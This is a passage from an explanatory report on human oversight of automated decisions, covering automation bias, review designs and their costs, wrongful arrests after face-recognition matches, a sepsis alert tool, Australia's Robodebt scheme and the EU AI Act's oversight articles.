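This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is often wrong. If the 95 percent machine recommends strikes and the reviewer can only cancel them, the reviewer prevents 30 wrongful strikes and cancels 48 valid ones. That is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a cancelled valid one. A machine that is accurate in tests may also become much less accurate in new conditions, and the tests may not include sabotage or a broken sensor. Removing the reviewer because the machine is accurate on average would leave nobody to notice these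 failures.

It makes more sense to change the reviewer's job. A person who repeats the machine's analysis of an image adds little if the machine is much better at reading images. The person could phone the site, check a record the machine didn't use, or decide whether the machine is working in conditions its developers tested. Reviewers should need specific evidence to override the machine when the main danger is rejecting good advice, and to approve any irreversible action. Supervisors should measure how often reviewers reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice, since reducing one mistake can increase the other.

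### How close the experiments come to real work

Most participants in these experiments work alone on prepared cases, and nobody gets hurt if they are wrong. A strike cell is a team with ranks, radio traffic and perhaps colleagues under fire. Its members may spend hours becoming convinced of something before any software gives them a label. Even the military experiment by Kahn and colleagues covers only half of automation bias. It measured whether people followed wrong advice, but not whether they missed things the machine had failed to flag.

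An officer who checks a name and score on a screen for 20 seconds is working much more like a volunteer in an experiment than the people in the Kabul and Uruzgan strikes were, who spent hours interpreting video together. The experiments are therefore better evidence about reviewing long target lists than about those strikes.

Clinical experiments are closer still, because many participants are doctors doing a version of their own job. But doctors given a written case can't examine the patient or order another test, either of which could reveal a mistake. They also face no interruptions and have no other patients waiting. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports an experiment closer to real conditions, in which 38 intensive-care doctors went through a physical simulation lasting about an hour.

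Organisations should use these results to choose which safeguard to try first, then test it on their own staff with planted mistakes. Selective warnings from other models have the best direct evidence of helping professionals who receive wrong advice, but that evidence comes from a single trial. Keeping the first answers separate is easy enough to try alongside the warnings.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Strength of evidence | Cost |
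|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and citations | Accepting an answer whose reasoning or source is poor | Mixed; they can raise accuracy but make wrong answers more convincing | Reading time |
| Confidence scores | Giving every answer the same scrutiny | Mixed; depends on whether the scores are accurate | Continual checking against real outcomes |
| Answering first | Letting the machine shape the first judgment | Moderate among volunteers; no clear advantage in the doctors' trial | About a minute per case in that trial |
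| Forced delay or required reasons | Approving without thinking | Limited, mostly from volunteers | Slower work and frustrated users |
| Ratings from other models | Missing a particular wrong answer | Promising; one randomised trial with planted errors | Running more models, which may share mistakes |
| Second human reader | Missing something another person would notice | Not tested in these trials; depends on separate evidence | Up to twice the staff time |
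| Considering the opposite | Confirmation bias | Good in an older student experiment; little for teams | Time to build and check another explanation |
| Training and warnings | Not knowing how the machine fails | Limited; trained doctors still followed wrong advice | Course time and regular practice |
| Accountability or rewards | Careless approval | Mixed; money helped, but imposed accountability did not help pilots | Defensive decisions if people fear blame |
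| Separate tasks for person and machine | Overriding a machine that is better at the task | Suggestive, from comparisons across studies | Redesigning the work |

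## Designing human review in medicine, policing and public benefits

Hospitals, police forces and benefits agencies also ask people to review machine-generated assessments. Their mistakes can put an innocent person in jail or leave a family without money, but they seldom kill anyone within minutes. How much designers can borrow from the military cases depends on whether someone can undo the decision, whether the affected person can object, how soon anyone learns whether it was right, how rare errors are, and how much harm a delay does.

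### What carries over from a strike

| | Drone strike | Sepsis alert in a hospital | Arrest after a face match | Demand to repay benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo a mistake? | No | Often, if staff notice in time | Only partly | Mostly, with a refund |
| Can the person object first? | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, if they understand the letter |
| When does the truth emerge? | Sometimes never | Within days | After weeks or months | Perhaps never, if the person pays |
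| Does waiting do harm? | Sometimes within minutes | Within hours | Occasionally | Rarely |

The biggest difference from military strikes is that the affected person can often speak. Zemari Ahmadi could have explained his water containers, but nobody in the Kabul strike cell could ask him. A benefits agency can ask the claimant, who has payslips that the agency lacks, so an objection can be an independent check. This check only works for people who know how to object and dare to. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a low number of appeals may reflect ignorance of the procedure or fear of the consequences, so an agency can't treat it as proof that its decisions were right.

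A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, so it can compare its reviewers' decisions with the outcomes every month. A benefits agency may never learn that a debt was false, because some people pay demands they don't understand. The agency has to investigate a random sample of its own decisions to find out how often it is wrong.

A nurse or caseworker who sees one wrong output a month gets as little practice at recognising errors as a Patriot crew did, so planted test cases are useful in medicine, policing and public benefits too.

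Delay matters much more in some settings than in others. Doctors can't leave a patient with suspected sepsis untreated until a second opinion arrives the next day, but they can start antibiotics, which are easy to stop, and review the decision afterwards. Police investigating an old cheque fraud can normally finish checking before they arrest anyone, and they should, because releasing an innocent person doesn't undo the time spent in jail. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* describes a woman whom US marshals arrested at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children.

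### A face match that nobody corroborated

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Facial-recognition software had matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank when someone presented the cheque.

Osorio sued the detective, and in November 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". No court has yet established what the detective did, but the complaint alleges that the department's policy already treated a match as a lead, not proof of identity. If so, the software misidentified Osorio, and the department had the right rule but nothing to stop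 an officer from skipping it.

Other departments have had the same problem. A Washington Post investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that police had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated facial recognition result a "100% match". The Post knew of at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States, and by June 2026 Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counted 15. These counts include only cases that became public, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing the number of searches and arrests.

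Better software won't fully solve this. A face search ranks the people in a database by how closely they resemble the suspect. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, and a more accurate program may just find a closer lookalike. Biometric Update notes that the best algorithms now show very small differences between demographic groups in government tests. That is an improvement, since most of the people wrongly arrested were Black, but it doesn't stop the software from matching lookalikes.

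Asking a witness to confirm the match is also a weak check. The software chose the person because they look like the culprit, so an honest witness may pick them out too, even if they are innocent. Evidence about where the person was, such as a work record or a phone's location, doesn't depend on what they look like. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, the city's officers may no longer arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up.

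Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen 91 percent since 2023, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). The drop suggests that police became more cautious about searching, but it isn't evidence that they check the remaining matches well. A department could enforce that check by designing its warrant form so that an officer can't submit a face match without entering separate evidence, which a supervisor and the judge would then see.

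### An alarm that repeated the doctors' suspicions

Epic, which supplies hospital record systems, sold many American hospitals a tool that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the tool on the records of 38,455 hospital stays. At the threshold they examined, it would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

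About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Only 183 were for patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, so a nurse would have had to follow up about 38 alerts to find one patient who needed the warning. Michigan's hospital had paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses worried that there were too many.

The study measured the tool's accuracy, not how many alerts staff ignored. But a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably reasonable, but dismissing alerts can become a habit.

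A later Michigan study found that the tool was less accurate when judged only on its earlier scores. The researchers took pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without, and counted how often the tool gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis. It did so 87 percent of the time when they included scores from the whole hospital stay, but 62 percent of the time when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the figure was 53 percent, barely better than chance.

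The tool had apparently picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. A doctor who took its high score as confirmation would have been counting the same evidence twice, like the Patriot crew, whose IFF query repeated information the software had already used. Epic has since revised the tool, so these figures describe the older version. Hospitals should test any replacement on scores from before staff suspected sepsis, because a later warning is of little use.

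### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If a person didn't supply better records, the system often spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights.

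Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. The annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, but its assessments were still machine-generated, and they misidentified honest people as debtors. Officials previously tended to treat a mismatch with the tax data as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

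The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average did not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal those rulings to a court. It corrected some people's debts but kept using averages. Similarly, analysts noticed the school in Minab, but nobody changed its record in the target database.

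The Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government refunded what it had collected and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Money can't undo all of the harm. The commission also heard from families who had lost relatives to suicide.

A caseworker who checked each letter against the averaged figure would have approved nearly all of them. Someone needed to ask whether an average could establish a debt, and to have the authority to stop the letters if it could not.

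### What a second reader costs

Suppose software at a benefits agency recommends stopping 200 payments a day, and 4 percent of those recommendations are wrong. That is eight wrong recommendations and 192 correct ones. A caseworker spends six minutes on each, catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 2 percent of the correct ones. The agency therefore accepts four wrong recommendations a day and rejects about four correct ones.

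The agency could have a second reader check every case the caseworker approves. If the reader spends 15 minutes on each case, phones the employer and catches half of the four remaining mistakes, two get through. A reader who spends six minutes looking at the same file the caseworker saw might catch only one in 20, which leaves 3.8 mistakes on average.

To compare the costs, suppose that staff time costs $50 an hour and that each correct recommendation a reader rejects costs $100 in lost money and repeated work. Suppose also that the reader with separate evidence rejects 2 percent of correct recommendations, while the reader with the same file rejects none.

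| Design | Mistakes that get through each day | Correct recommendations rejected | Staff hours | Cost of each further mistake prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker only | 4 | 4 | 20 | $350 |
| Plus a reader with the same file | 3.8 | 4 | 39 | $4,800 |
| Plus a reader with separate evidence | 2 | 8 | 68 | $1,400 |
| Plus a reader with separate evidence for the riskiest quarter | 2.5 | 5 | 32 | $460 |

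The reader with the same file costs the least to employ for a full check, but prevents so few mistakes that preventing each one costs more than three times as much as it does with separate evidence. Review by the reader with separate evidence takes 48 hours of staff time a day, or $2,400, and wrongly rejects almost four correct recommendations, which adds about $380. It prevents two mistakes, at about $1,400 each. That is worth paying if a wrongly stopped payment typically leads to unpaid rent and an eviction notice, but not if it only delays $80 by three days.

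The last row assumes that the agency can find the quarter of cases that contain three of the four remaining mistakes. These might be cases where earnings are irregular or two sources disagree. Extending the second reading to all the other cases would prevent only one more mistake every two days, at about $4,200 per mistake prevented. As with target lists, the reader should still get a few random cases from the rest, because even an excellent reader can't catch a mistake in a file they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

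Delay can change the answer. Each day's cases take 48 hours to review, which requires six people working eight-hour days. If the agency has only four, they can read 128 cases a day and the backlog grows by 64 cases a day. After ten working days, a new case waits five days. The wait does claimants little harm here because their payments continue, but if the software were recommending new payments, claimants would be waiting for money. If the second reading adds a day and each day's wait costs $10 per case, the cost of preventing a mistake rises from $1,400 to about $2,350.

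The mistakes the caseworker missed are also likely to be the ones that are difficult to catch. If the second reader catches a quarter of them instead of half, the $1,400 becomes $2,800. An agency can estimate the true rate with planted cases before it hires anyone. It could also try a second AI model as the reader, but *Beyond accuracy* cautions that agreement between models from the same family is not independent evidence.

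### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in policing, medicine and public benefits. It excludes systems used only for military purposes. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, decide not to use them, override them and stop them.

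Article 14 also names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a modest goal, given that trained doctors still followed wrong advice in experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law's focus on developers, because the bias is caused partly by a system's design and partly by the conditions in which people use it. A hospital, for example, decides how much time a doctor has to check the system's advice, even if the developer puts a warning on the screen.

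The European Commission's *Article 26* partly fills this gap by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't set a minimum review time or a maximum error rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that "effective" oversight remains hard to define, which makes compliance hard to test.

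The rules on biometric identification are more specific. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The separate checks could also amount to two officers looking at the same two photographs. Article 26 gives suspects firmer protection, because police may not use a match from recorded images as the only basis for a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone. This rule resembles the policy in Florence, so its value will depend on whether police forces build it into their procedures.

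None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the date for systems in areas such as policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The later date also applies to systems that decide who gets public benefits. For AI built into regulated products, including many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

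The Act might not have covered Robodebt at all. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. A government that wants to prevent another Robodebt needs a law about automated decisions, whether or not they involve AI.

### The case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He thinks such policies can make matters worse, because an agency can more easily adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm if it promises that a person will check the results. If the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who checked the results.

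Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

The strongest evidence against his pessimism comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correctly calculated ones.

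Staff often noticed when a family's score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Later events suggest they chose well, because the county, after investigating, opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and for 15 percent of the others in that range.

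Staff were less good at resisting scores that were too high. The software marked the riskiest calls as "mandatory" to investigate, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They investigated 66 percent of all calls with this mark and 57 percent of those marked by mistake. The nine-point gap shows some ability to recognize the mistakes, but not much. De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the wrong scores only with the scores the model should have produced, which may not have reflected the family's true risk.

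The staff were unusually well placed to review the score. They had heard the call, could open the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The records gave them an independent check because they still held the correct history when the software had lost it. A new employee who has always had the score might do worse. Even the experienced staff apparently did not discover the fault, because they saw only the score and not the data behind it.

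In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, but think organisations can design it well. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Reviewers need information they can notice and interpret, and the authority and means to intervene. Other people should watch for patterns across many cases and be able to retrain or redesign the system. In Allegheny County, someone in that role could have looked for the sudden run of zeros in the data. At the Australian agency, someone would have had to act on the tribunal's rulings.

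Gaube and colleagues tried their planning template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find problems; in hiring, for example, two overseers could each assume that the other was responsible. Finding such problems is useful, but it doesn't show that the template reduces harm. They also concede that immediate human oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI agents interact.

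An organisation can formally meet all of these conditions and still have reviewers who approve recommendations carelessly. The detective in Kentucky presumably had the authority to investigate further and the means to find out where Osorio had been. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a theory that overseers also need self-control and suitable intentions. Incentives affect both. In Allegheny County, staff needed permission to reject the software's strongest recommendation but not to follow it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers for a written reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation, and auditing a sample of the decisions in which they accept it.

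The Allegheny staff oversaw their algorithm fairly well, so Green's general claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong. But he is right that agencies should have to show that human review works before they rely on it. An agency can test this by planting errors in a trial before it launches a system. If its reviewers miss most of them, the agency has no basis for telling the public that human review will protect anyone.

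### When to drop the check, the machine or the use

Some human checks aren't worth keeping. If the software in the benefits example improved until only one of its 200 daily recommendations was wrong, the caseworker would catch one mistake every two days and reject about four correct recommendations every day. Preventing each mistake would then cost about $2,800 instead of $350. If a mistake does $1,000 of harm and the agency can quickly reverse it, the agency should stop the routine check and spend part of the savings on random audits and a good appeals service.

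An agency can also let software approve straightforward claims by itself, since a wrong approval costs the agency some money and a review would make everyone wait. A person should still decide on refusals and be able to ask the claimant for evidence.

It is better to drop an AI tool when it adds little to what staff already know. Suppose a hospital's sepsis tool does barely better than chance before doctors suspect sepsis. The nurses who answer its alarms could use that time to check patients' temperature and blood pressure more often. The hospital should compare the tool with these extra checks, because the tool may be better than nothing and still be a worse use of nurses' time.

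Some uses should not go ahead, whoever reviews them. Even a careful caseworker can't work out what someone earned in a particular fortnight from their annual income alone, so the agency has to get the payslips or drop the debt. Likewise, police who have a face match and no way to find separate evidence should not arrest the person, however many officers agree that the two photographs look alike.
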